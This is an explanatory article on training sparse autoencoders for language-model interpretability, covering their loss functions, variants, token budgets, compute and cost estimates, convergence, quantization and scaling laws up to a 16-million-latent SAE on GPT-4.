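# Training budgets for sparse autoencoders, and when their results can be trusted

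## What a sparse autoencoder is and what its training budget consists of

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. The activation has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small open model, and 768 in GPT-2 small.

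A single entry of the vector seldom has one meaning, and it may be high for several unrelated kinds of text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), an early application of SAEs to language models, starts from a possible explanation called superposition. Under this hypothesis, a model represents more features (properties of the text, such as being a legal citation) than its vector has entries, and each feature has a direction in the vector space instead of its own entry. The directions overlap, so this works only if few features are present at once. If the hypothesis is right, each activation is a weighted sum of a few directions from a long, unknown list. Training an SAE is an attempt to recover that list from many activations.

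### One activation vector through the network

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the most used benchmark suite for SAEs, write the standard network and its training loss as follows:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here x is the activation. The encoder, with matrix W_E and bias b_E, turns x into h, which has one entry for each hidden unit, or latent. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's column of W_D, called its decoder direction, and adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂. The loss L is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the latents' values. The SAE's width is its number of latents, which is usually much larger than the number of entries in x.

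For example, take an activation with two entries, x = (3, 4), and an SAE with three latents whose decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the encoder use the same directions, with biases of −4, −4 and −1, and let the decoder bias be zero. Multiplying x by the encoder gives 3, 4 and 5. Adding the biases gives −1, 0 and 4, and applying ReLU gives h = (0, 0, 4), so only one latent is active. The decoder returns 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2), which differs from x by (0.6, 0.8), a squared error of 1. With λ = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.4, for a loss of 1.4.

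The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, would now change them to bring the third latent closer to 5, where the reconstruction is exact. It would stop short of 5 because the loss with this penalty is lowest at 4.95. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes this shrinking of all values toward zero as a major drawback of the penalty. The first two latents could also rebuild x exactly, as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), but the penalty would then be 0.7 instead of 0.5, so it favours the sparser solution, which uses only the third latent.

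Trainers usually hold every decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the latents' values and lengthening the decoder directions to match.

### How the variants keep most latents at zero

L0 is the average number of latents active per token, and the variants differ mainly in how they control it. In the ReLU version with the L1 penalty shown above, the researcher controls L0 indirectly, by trying values of λ until L0 is in the desired range. TopK, the version that Gao and colleagues favour, drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals k and the loss is the reconstruction error alone.

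A fixed k gives a comma as many latents as a dense technical term. BatchTopK instead fixes the average L0 over a whole training batch, so some tokens get more latents than others, according to *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, Decode Research's manual for a widely used software library. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold θ, passes values above θ unchanged and sets everything else to zero. The optimizer has to learn the thresholds, usually under a penalty on L0 itself, and it uses an approximate gradient because the jump at θ has no usable one. The training budget depends on the variant. For the original JumpReLU loss, Decode Research recommends 2 billion tokens or more.

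The Matryoshka variant adds reconstruction losses at nested widths. An SAE of width 16,384, for example, is trained to reconstruct the activation from its first 4,096 latents alone, from its first 8,192, and from all of them. This is meant to reduce feature absorption, in which a general latent stops activating on cases that a more specific latent covers. An SAE with latents for "red" and "colour" activates both on every red thing. It becomes sparser if the second latent comes to mean "colour, except red", but that latent is much harder to interpret. The nested losses push general features into the early latents, but they make training steps slower.

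All variants can develop dead latents, which have stopped activating on any input. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activation, and without countermeasures they found up to 90 percent of latents dead. A latent whose output is always zero contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the main loss provides no gradient to reactivate it. Their remedy is an auxiliary loss that takes the SAE's remaining error, e = x − x̂, and builds an estimate ê of it from dead latents only, typically the 512 with the highest values. The term ‖e − ê‖² is added to the main loss with a small weight of about 1/32. This gives the dead latents a gradient toward reconstructing what the active latents missed, and adds about 10 percent to the computation. Initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder also helps a lot.

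### Scores in place of an answer key

Researchers rely on proxies to judge an SAE trained on a real language model, because nobody has a list of the model's true features to compare with the SAE's decoder directions. Training the model produces weights, but no record of which concepts they encode, in which directions, or whether the sum-of-directions picture holds throughout. The direct comparison is possible on artificial data. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used synthetic activations built from 16,384 known directions and could measure how many of them an SAE had found.

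The proxies closest to the training objective measure reconstruction. Explained variance compares the SAE's squared error with the error of always guessing the average activation:

explained variance = 1 − (error of the SAE) / (error of the average)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average. The score should be reported with L0, because allowing more active latents makes reconstruction easier. Even at equal L0, a high score doesn't guarantee a useful SAE. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct perfectly by keeping a separate latent for every possible vector, but nobody would learn anything from it.

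Loss recovered measures the effect on the language model's own predictions. If H_orig is the model's next-token loss when intact, H* its loss with x̂ in place of x, and H₀ its loss with the activation set to zero, then

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Suppose the three losses are 2.0, 2.5 and 12.0. The score is then 9.5/10, or 95 percent. It looks high partly because deleting an activation does so much damage that almost any reconstruction recovers most of the gap. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, trained on GPT-4, scored 98.2 percent by this formula. But with the reconstruction substituted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a language model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation. SAEs with similar high scores can therefore differ greatly in how much they miss.

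Sparse probing tests whether the SAE has isolated a concept that people can label. For each concept, Karvonen and colleagues find the k latents whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples, then train a simple classifier on those latents alone. They focus on k = 1 and use 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a profession in a biography. The test covers only concepts that someone guessed the model should represent and then labelled, which are a small part of what the model represents.

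In automated interpretability scoring, a language model reads text that activates a latent and writes a description of the latent. A language model acting as judge then uses the description to predict which new passages activate the latent. SAEBench reports the judge's accuracy on 14 passages per latent, 10 of them random. If none of the random passages activate the latent, a judge that always answers "no" would score about 71 percent. Cunningham and colleagues used an older version of this score, the correlation between predicted and actual activation values, which is not comparable with an SAEBench accuracy.

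The other SAEBench scores are more specialised:

- The absorption score uses first-letter tasks. It measures how much of a feature such as "starts with S" has leaked from its main latents into others.
- Spurious correlation removal starts from a classifier that has picked up a misleading cue, for instance gender where it should use profession. It measures how much accuracy returns when the evaluator zeroes the latents tied to the cue.
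- Targeted probe perturbation zeroes the latents for one class and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.
- RAVEL changes one attribute of an entity through its latents, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other attributes stay put.
- The unlearning score measures how far suppressing certain latents removes hazardous biology knowledge while sparing the rest.

### Three quantities called "the number of tokens"

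Each training example for an SAE is the activation at one token, so researchers measure training in tokens. That count can refer to different quantities. The token budget is the total number of activations the optimizer processes during the run, including repeats. The number of unique activations counts each repeated activation only once. The number of optimizer steps is the number of weight updates, which equals the token budget divided by the batch size because the optimizer averages over one batch for each update. The SAEBench recipe has a budget of 500 million tokens and a batch size of 2,048, which gives about 244,000 steps.

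It is easy to confuse training steps with tokens. In discussing training progress, Karvonen and colleagues write that "500M is the total number of training steps". At their batch size, that would be about a trillion tokens.

The training budget and the number of unique activations differ when trainers store activations and replay them. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, treat the unique count as a measure of coverage and the budget as a measure of optimization effort. If a feature occurs with probability p at each token and tokens are independent, a store of U activations lacks the feature with probability (1 − p)^U. For a feature that occurs once in a million tokens, that probability is about 37 percent with a million stored activations and under 1 percent with five million. Replay cannot supply a feature that is absent from the store. Neighbouring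 tokens in a text are correlated, so the formula gives only a rough guide.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) includes an extreme case of replay, an SAE deliberately trained on too few distinct activations. Its budget was 32,768,000 tokens, but it had only 12,288 different activations, each repeated about 2,700 times. At the other extreme, some runs generate activations as they train. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) does this for transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that predict a layer component's output from its input. The table compares four runs.

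| Run | Token budget | Unique activations | Batch size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues, standard recipe | 500 million | up to 500 million | 2,048 | 244,000 |
| Koriagin and colleagues, one replayed run | 1.28 billion | 20 million | 4,096 | 312,500 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* | 3.2 billion | up to 3.2 billion | 32,768 | 98,000 |
| Gao and colleagues, ReLU baseline on GPT-2 small | 51.2 billion | 6.4 billion | 131,072 | 391,000 |

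The transcoders had more than six times the budget of the SAEBench recipe but trained for well under half as many steps. How much this matters depends on whether training runs to convergence. Gao and colleagues found that different batch sizes reached about the same loss at convergence with well-chosen settings, but that batch size made a substantial difference when the goal was the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation.

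The language model can process more text than the training budget includes. *Cross-Layer TopK* kept at most 512 tokens from each sequence and discarded the rest, so that each batch would mix many different texts, but the language model still had to process the discarded tokens.

### Three meanings of convergence

"Trained to convergence" most often means that the loss has stopped falling. Gao and colleagues use it in this sense, up to a small margin, and *Cross-Layer TopK* justifies its 3.2 billion training tokens on the same grounds, since the reconstruction loss had plateaued by then. A flat loss curve is weaker evidence of convergence when the recipe also lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change. The SAEBench recipe lowers it to zero over the last 20 percent of training, so the loss barely changes near the end because the weights barely change. A better test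 is to train for longer and check whether the final loss is lower.

Benchmark scores can level off at a different point in training. Karvonen and colleagues scored TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents before training and at five checkpoints between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Many scores made most of their gains by 50 million tokens and improved slowly afterwards. They warn that a small gain in score may correspond to a large gain in quality, and that wider SAEs may merit larger budgets. The scores are also noisy, so those that look flat may still be improving slightly.

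The most demanding meaning is that a second run finds the same latents. Latents have no fixed order, so a matching algorithm first pairs each latent in one SAE with one in the other, making the paired directions agree as closely as possible overall. Researchers then count the pairs that point in nearly the same direction. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) distinguish this reproducibility from what they call functional behaviour, meaning reconstruction and benchmark scores. They cite earlier work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who got substantially different features when they trained SAEs on the same data with different seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices).

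The toy case shows how this can happen, since two different sets of latents rebuilt (3, 4) exactly and the penalty decided between them. Over millions of activations and thousands of latents, several dictionaries may do about equally well. Ghosh and colleagues prove that as the amount of data grows, SAEs trained on all of it and on a random part of it approach the same features, but they assume that every best solution contains the same features. If that assumption fails, no number of training tokens will make two runs agree.

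## The cost of one research-scale run: the SAEBench recipe on Gemma-2-2B

Training an SAE on more tokens won't settle every question about it, but the compute each token takes can be calculated from the sizes of the SAE and the language model. The SAEBench SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, are a good example for this calculation because Karvonen and colleagues published their full recipe.

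Karvonen and colleagues collected activations at layer 12 from the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of the model reads from and adds to. The text came from the Pile, a large public dataset, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. For each SAE variant, they used three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target L0 values, doubling from 20 to 640. The learning rate rose to 3 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 1,000 steps, and the sparsity penalty, in variants that have one, rose over the first 5,000. They also rescaled the activations to a mean squared norm of 1 so that the same settings would work across layers and models.

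All the SAEs train on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, whatever their width. This makes them simple to compare, but a wide SAE gets less data per latent. At an L0 of 80, the average latent activates on about 2.4 million training tokens at width 16,384 and on only 610,000 at width 65,536. If the recipe leaves any SAEs undertrained, they are most likely the widest ones.

### Counting the operations

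The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. When a language model processes a token, it multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a sum, which makes 2 FLOPs per parameter. Only the layers up to the chosen one have to run, so

model cost per token ≈ 2 × (parameters in the layers used)

*Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, lists 2,024,517,888 non-embedding parameters, or about 77.9 million for each of the 26 layers. If layers are numbered from 0, as is usual in code, the output of layer 12 comes after 13 layers, exactly half of them. Those 13 layers hold 1.01 billion parameters and take 2.02 billion FLOPs (GFLOP) per token. If numbering starts at 1, the output comes after 12 layers, which take 1.87 GFLOP.

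The model's dimensions confirm the count per layer if the feed-forward dimension is taken as 9,216. The published figure of 18,432 covers two parallel halves of that size. Three matrices of 2,304 × 9,216 plus 14.2 million attention weights make 77.9 million weights. Using 18,432 instead would give 127 million for the three matrices alone.

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder with d × D weights each, where d is the length of the activation and D the width. Training costs about 6 FLOPs per weight. The forward pass takes 2, and the backward pass takes 4 because it computes one gradient for the weights and another for the values that entered the layer. Therefore

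SAE cost per token ≈ 6 × 2 × d × D = 12dD

With d = 2,304, this comes to 0.45 GFLOP at width 16,384 and 1.81 GFLOP at width 65,536. Running Gemma takes 2.02 GFLOP, which is more compute than a single SAE of either width uses. The SAE would use more than Gemma only at widths above about 73,000.

The first formula omits the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones in its sequence, which adds at most 5 percent to Gemma's compute at this sequence length. The second formula is slightly too high because it includes a gradient for the activation x, which training doesn't need. Code that skips this gradient uses about 5 FLOPs per weight instead of 6.

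### From operations to dollars

Calculating the price also requires the speed a GPU reaches in practice and its hourly rent. *Adam Karvonen's Shortform*, a collection of forum notes by a lead author of SAEBench, puts a run of six SAEs of width 16K on 200 million tokens at about six hours on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, or about $1.20, which implies a rent of $0.20 an hour. Forum discussion of SAEBench puts the same run at one dollar, including the cost of generating the activations.

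By the formulas above, training six such SAEs with one pass through half of Gemma takes 2.02 + 6 × 0.45 ≈ 4.74 GFLOP per token, or 9.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs for 200 million tokens. To finish in six hours, the card has to average 44 trillion FLOPs per second. Nvidia rates it at about 71 trillion for 16-bit matrix arithmetic. The run would therefore need 62 percent of the card's peak, which is high but possible, so the one-dollar estimate is believable.

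The actual SAEBench recipe uses two and a half times as many tokens. The table shows its cost at the same speed and rental rate, excluding idle time, failed runs and the researcher's time.

| Run on 500 million tokens | FLOPs | RTX 3090 hours | Total price | Price per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE, width 16,384 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 7.8 | $1.57 | $1.57 |
| One SAE, width 65,536 | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 12.1 | $2.43 | $2.43 |
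| Six SAEs, width 16,384 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 15.0 | $3.00 | $0.50 |
| Six SAEs, width 65,536 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 40.8 | $8.16 | $1.36 |

The estimate in the last row doesn't account for memory limits. At full precision, each weight needs 16 bytes during training: 4 for its value, 4 for its gradient and 8 for the two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimizer. An SAE of width 65,536 has 302 million weights and needs 4.8 GB, so six need 29 GB, which is more than the 24 GB on an RTX 3090. Two groups of three would fit, but Gemma would have to process the text twice, raising the total to about $9.40. Even so, training seven variants at three widths and six sparsities, 126 SAEs in all, would cost about $100.

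Testing can cost more than training. On an RTX 3090, the full set of SAEBench evaluations takes 110 minutes for one SAE of width 16K, after 152 minutes of setup that later SAEs can reuse. (Karvonen and colleagues also give a total of 65 minutes, which matches their times for the individual tests only without RAVEL, the slowest.) Evaluating the six SAEs of the one-dollar run would therefore take about 13.5 hours, more than twice the training time. A researcher who wants to save money on a quick experiment would do better to drop some evaluations than to cut the token budget.

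Early training runs on smaller models were also short. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues used 5 to 50 million activations, passed over them one to three times, and finished in under an hour on one A40 GPU. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* later reported much longer training. One version took around 20 hours and cost perhaps $10, partly because the trainer had to restart dead latents three times and wait each time for the loss to settle. With a new loss term for dead latents, 300 million tokens seemed to be enough. According to a later correction in the post, that term had a bug, and shrinking the SAE also reduces dead latents, so some of the apparent saving may have come from the smaller width.

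### Sharing, streaming and storing activations

The per-SAE prices in the table fall because several SAEs can train on the same activations. When n of them share one pass through the language model,

cost per SAE per token ≈ (model cost) / n + 12dD

At width 16,384, training six SAEs together instead of one reduces the compute for each by 68 percent, from 2.48 to 0.79 GFLOP per token. At width 65,536 the reduction is only 44 percent, because the SAE's own arithmetic, which cannot be shared, is a larger part of the total. Sharing works well for sweeps over sparsities or variants, and it also makes the SAEs easier to compare because they all train on identical data.

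SAEs that train at the same time can share one stream of activations. In the SAEBench recipe, Gemma fills a buffer with 250,000 activations, and the trainer draws random batches from it to break up runs of neighbouring tokens. Gemma refills the buffer whenever it is half empty. At 16 bits per number, the buffer takes up only 1.2 GB. The recipe saves no activations to disk, so training another SAE later means running Gemma again.

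The alternative is a cache, in which the trainer saves every activation and reads it back for each new SAE. One Gemma-2-2B activation takes up 4,608 bytes at 16 bits per number, so 500 million of them fill 2.3 terabytes, unless the trainer replays a smaller set. The language model's cost then disappears from every later run, and reading speed can become the limit instead. If the GPU performs C FLOPs per second, it trains on C / (12dD) activations per second, and each activation has 2d bytes. The disk therefore has to deliver

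2d × C / (12dD) = C / (6D) bytes per second

The length of the activation cancels out, so it doesn't affect the required read speed. At 44 trillion FLOPs per second, training an SAE of width 16,384 requires reading about 450 megabytes per second, which is near the limit of a cheap solid-state drive. A width of 4,096 requires 1.8 gigabytes per second, and a width of 65,536 requires only 110 megabytes. The disk limits training speed when the SAE is narrow or the GPU is fast.

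A public experiment with GPT-2 small ran into both limits. Its developers stored activations for 678 million tokens, about 2 terabytes, on Amazon's S3 cloud storage and read them back over the network. On a GPU with 16 GB of memory, an ordinary TopK SAE with 24,576 latents could process only about 50 megabytes per second, so computation was the bottleneck. They then switched to an SAE that splits the latents into 32 groups and sends each activation through just one group. It could process around 550 megabytes per second, but the standard software for reading from S3 couldn't sustain more than 250. They wrote a parallel downloader that exceeded 1,000 megabytes per second, and with it they trained on 300 million activations in 26 minutes, not counting the time to generate the activations.

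Caching activations saves money for someone who owns the disks or trains many SAEs in quick succession. For an occasional run, renting storage for even one day costs more than generating the activations again. At a reported S3 price of about $0.79 per terabyte per day, storing the 2.3 terabytes for Gemma would cost $1.82 a day, while regenerating them on a rented RTX 3090 costs about $1.28.

### Training on the model's predictions

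In standard training, the reconstruction x̂ only has to be close to x. End-to-end training, which Dan Braun and colleagues proposed in 2024, also feeds x̂ through the remaining layers of the language model and penalises changes in the predicted probabilities for the next token. The change is measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The penalty therefore targets whether the model still behaves the same with the reconstruction in place, which is often what researchers care about. But end-to-end training also removes most of the savings described so far. The language model has to run to its last layer, the gradient has to travel back through it, and SAEs can no longer share the main computation, because each one's reconstruction gives different predictions.

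Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, estimated that the compute needed to run the language model could rise by a factor of up to 48: four for the extra passes, two for running all layers instead of half, and six for the lost sharing. This is probably too high for Gemma-2-2B, because the second forward pass can start at layer 13 and the backward pass needs no gradients for the language model's fixed weights. The necessary operations, including the final step that turns a vector into token probabilities, take about 11.6 GFLOP per token, against 2.02 for ordinary training. With the lost sharing, the factor is about 34, which is still enough to explain why few people train this way.

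Karvonen's alternative is to train on reconstruction error for most of the run and to add the prediction term only at the end. In his main comparison, every SAE had a budget of 500 million tokens, and the cheaper method used the combined loss for the last 25 million. That loss is

L = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α × KL), with α = ‖x − x̂‖² / KL

The trainer recomputes α for every batch and treats it as a constant in the gradient step. The two terms therefore always have equal size, although their raw values differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000 depending on the model and layer. The total also stays on the scale of the old loss, so the learning rate and any sparsity penalty can carry over without a new search.

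On Gemma-2-2B, with 65K latents, the short finetune matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 and 160 active latents per token, and took about half the time. With 20 active latents, it did worse and had not converged. The formulas above predict a similar saving, about 45 percent, for this experiment, in which Karvonen ran all of Gemma's layers even during the phase that needed less compute. If he had stopped at layer 12 in that phase and shared activations among six SAEs, the saving would have been about 80 percent.

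Both methods used batches of 1,024 consecutive tokens from a single text, whereas ordinary SAEs normally get shuffled data. Both also used a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a sixth of SAEBench's peak. The result therefore doesn't show how large the gap would be if each method had its own best settings. With 160 active latents, training on reconstruction error alone did as well as end-to-end training or slightly better, which suggests that the prediction term matters less when more latents are active.

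Better predictions also did not improve every benchmark score. In a separate test, Karvonen finetuned the published SAEBench SAEs for 15 million tokens. ReLU SAEs improved on sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse at spurious correlation removal. TopK SAEs changed less, and some of their scores moved in the opposite direction. SAEs trained end to end from the start scored lower than ordinary ones on several tests, including RAVEL and absorption, even though their effect on the model's predictions was similar. The short finetune seems well worth doing for someone tracing how latents cause a particular output, since it closed 20 to 50 percent of the remaining gap in next-token loss, but there is little reason in this evidence to do it for latents that match labelled concepts.

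### Fewer bits per number

The other way to save is to store numbers less precisely. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, tests the limits of this approach. Its only byline is the account name "chanind-goodfire". The author is very probably David Chanin, who wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and uses the name "chanind" on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

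The study compares eleven combinations of precision for the weights, the matrix multiplications and Adam's running averages. Its main SAEs are BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on 500 million tokens, on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B. Lower precision caused almost no loss in sparse probing on 113 tasks, measured by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With 8-bit running averages, AUROC fell by 0.0027 on Gemma and 0.0015 on Qwen, less than the largest differences between full-precision runs that differed only in their seed (0.0056 and 0.0040). Only 4-bit running averages produced a detectable drop on both models.

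The results were very different for reconstruction of unusually large activations. In Gemma, the activation at the first position in a sequence is nearly 14 times as long as an ordinary one. With 8-bit integer averages, the error at those positions was 23 times that of the full-precision SAE, and with an 8-bit floating-point format it was 66 times. With 16-bit averages the error rose by only 22 percent, though this figure, like the others on this test that showed little added error, comes from a single run.

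Stochastic rounding removes most of the damage. Ordinary rounding discards any update smaller than half the gap between two storable values, so a running average can stay stuck for thousands of steps. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with odds that make the result correct on average, so an update worth a fifth of the gap moves the stored value one time in five. The error on the large activations was then 2.1 times that of full precision. The method used no extra memory and added about 1.6 percent to the time per step.

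Goodfire deliberately excluded sequence-start positions from training, so this failure occurred on inputs unlike the SAEs' training data. Full-precision SAEs also reconstruct these positions poorly. Their error there was 2.8 times their error on ordinary tokens at a width of 32,768, and 17 times at 131,072. On the data the SAEs were trained on, 8-bit averages lowered explained variance only from 0.815 to 0.806. The 8-bit recipe looks safe for studying ordinary text, but risky for anyone who substitutes reconstructions at every position, since every sequence begins with one of these large activations.

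The sparsity of JumpReLU SAEs also varied with precision. With identical settings and a target L0 of 100, the full-precision run ended at 17 active latents per token, the 8-bit run at 70, and the 8-bit run with stochastic rounding at 86. The quantized averages distorted the updates to the learned thresholds. In a shorter test with one seed, keeping the thresholds' averages at full precision largely fixed this. A researcher who compared these SAEs without checking L0 would attribute differences caused by sparsity to precision.

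The savings matter most for wide SAEs. At 262,144 latents, 16-bit weights with 8-bit averages reduced peak memory from 49.6 to 22.5 GiB and the time per step from 0.179 to 0.127 seconds on an H100, a data-centre GPU. Combining these formats with recomputing intermediate values instead of storing them allowed an SAE with 1,048,576 latents to train on one H100. Goodfire ran it for only 200 steps, so its quality is unknown. At the measured speed, the SAEBench budget of 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours.

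The same timings provide a second check on the cost of an ordinary run. Step time grew almost exactly in proportion to width between 262,144 and 786,432 latents, as the 12dD formula predicts, and the full-precision step works out to about 166 trillion FLOPs per second. If that speed also holds for smaller SAEs and for Gemma itself, the full recipe would take 3.2 hours for one SAE of width 65,536. At an assumed $2.50 per hour, it would cost $8, compared with $2.43 on the slower consumer card.

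Goodfire also varied the token budget from 114 million to 909 million at three widths up to 524,288. The probing scores of the twelve SAEs all fell within 0.017 of each other, well below the 0.028 difference that the test could reliably detect. Judged by this score alone, a one-dollar run on 200 million tokens would do as well as a run on more than four times as many tokens.

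## Training at the largest scale: 16 million latents on GPT-4

Training on 200 million tokens may be enough for a good probing score, but it is far too little for a very wide SAE to converge. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 for 40 billion tokens, 200 times as many, and ran out of compute before it converged.

The OpenAI team took activations from a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4, using texts of 64 tokens. OpenAI has not published how many entries each GPT-4 activation vector has. Even with only 768 entries, as in GPT-2 small, an SAE with 16 million latents would have 26 billion weights and need about 410 GB of memory during training, so the team split it 512 ways. In a TopK SAE, the parts have to exchange their largest latent values at every training step to find the k largest overall.

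The team also saved computation by skipping multiplications by zero. Without this, training takes 12dD FLOPs per token, from six matrix multiplications of 2dD each. Five of them need only the few active latents, but the encoder's forward pass has to compute every latent to find the largest. In the limit of extreme sparsity, the total falls to 2dD, a sixth of the original, but it still grows in proportion to width.

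### Two rules for choosing a budget

One way to set the budget is to fix the compute and look for the width and training length that together give the lowest error, even if more training would lower it further. Gao and colleagues write this error as L(C), where C is the compute. For GPT-4, they fitted

L = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

Here L is the share of variance that the SAE fails to explain, and C is the training compute as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The formula gives an L of 0.31 when C is one ten-millionth and 0.24 when C is one hundred-thousandth. Halving the part of L above 0.09 takes about 3,800 times as much compute.

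The other way is to fix the width and train to convergence. The error at that point, L(N), is the lowest the method can reach with N latents, however much compute is used. The best learning rate for L(N) is about a quarter of the best rate for L(C).

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained ReLU SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. For the widest, Anthropic's largest SAE at the time, they used the compute rule, choosing the number of steps that minimised the training loss for a fixed amount of compute. In their sweeps, the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps as compute increased, so a larger budget left each latent with less training.

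Gao and colleagues call the compute rule "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. The rule makes sense for a language model, because people usually care only about its predictions. With an SAE, people want the latents, and the reconstruction is only a means of finding them. The rule chooses a width by comparing reconstruction errors across widths, but a wider SAE has an easier task because its information bottleneck is looser.

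An SAE with 32 active latents represents each activation by a choice of 32 latents and their values. The choice alone can carry about 426 bits of information at a width of 131,072, and about 650 bits at 16.8 million. The wider SAE can therefore have a lower error without having better latents, because it has more directions to choose from.

The same objection applies to converged SAEs of different widths, so training to convergence doesn't make their errors comparable either. But if two SAEs have the same width and both have converged, a difference in error can't come from one of them having stopped early. This is a good reason to train to convergence when comparing training methods. Gao and colleagues think the ideal budget in practice lies somewhere between the two rules.

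### What a doubling of width costs

The number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as N^0.6 on GPT-2 small and N^0.65 on GPT-4, where N is the number of latents. With the GPT-4 exponent, doubling N requires 2^0.65 ≈ 1.57 times as many tokens. Each token also takes twice as much SAE compute, so total SAE compute rises by a factor of about 3.1. On GPT-2 small the factor is about 3.0. The language model's compute rises only with the number of tokens.

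| Width multiplied by | Tokens to convergence | SAE compute | Tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 1.57 | × 3.1 | × 0.78 |
| 16 | × 6.1 | × 97 | × 0.38 |
| 128 | × 23 | × 3,000 | × 0.18 |

The last row corresponds to going from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million. Gao and colleagues point out that the trend must break eventually, because otherwise the number of tokens that train each latent would approach zero. The exponents are also uncertain because the learning-rate sweeps were coarse, the GPT-4 fits are especially noisy, and the number of tokens needed depends on the learning rate. In one sweep over widths from 2,048 to 65,536, convergence took between 0.6 billion and 7.9 billion tokens, depending on width and learning rate.

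Even the lowest of these figures is above the 500 million tokens in the SAEBench recipe, but the SAEBench SAEs aren't necessarily undertrained, because Gao and colleagues used much larger batches in most experiments. At 131,072 tokens per batch, 0.6 billion tokens give only about 4,600 weight updates, while the SAEBench recipe makes 244,000. The number of tokens needed also depends on the layer. On GPT-2 small, SAEs for earlier layers needed noticeably more tokens to converge.

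The benefit of a doubling follows from a second formula, which Gao and colleagues fitted to converged GPT-4 SAEs with n latents, of which k are active:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

The fitted values are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider, and the second is a floor that width can't lower. With 32 active latents and a width of 131,072, the terms are 0.220 and 0.199, for an error of 0.419. Doubling the width lowers the first term by about 11 percent, which brings the error down to 0.395. This takes three times the SAE compute and removes less than 6 percent of the error. With 128 active latents, the first term falls by 14 percent per doubling, because γ is negative. The formula holds only while k, the number of active latents, is small compared with the number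 of dimensions in the activation.

The floor surprised Gao and colleagues, since a large enough SAE could in principle reconstruct everything. They hypothesize that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, and perhaps some pure noise. To see how noise behaves, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with 768 entries. The error fell with SAE width with an exponent of only −0.04, against about −0.26 on real GPT-2 small activations, so doubling the width removed about 3 percent of the error on noise and 16 percent on activations. The experiment shows that noise would produce such a bend in the curve, but not that GPT-4's activations contain it.

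Gao and colleagues also found that, with k held fixed, larger language models needed wider SAEs to reach a given error and benefited less from each increase in width.

### Where the 16-million-latent run stopped

The SAE was trained on 40 billion tokens, or about 2,400 per latent. If 80 latents were active on each token, the average latent would have activated on about 190,000 training tokens. The corresponding figure for a SAEBench SAE with 65,536 latents was 610,000, even though its training budget was one eightieth the size.

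Gao and colleagues say in an appendix that they lacked the compute to train this SAE to convergence. They therefore left it out of the consistent series used for the convergence law and plotted only its best checkpoint for comparison. The run shows that their method works at this scale, but its final error is only an upper bound on the error that an SAE with 16 million latents can reach. Comparisons that use it as a baseline for a new method need to account for its incomplete training.

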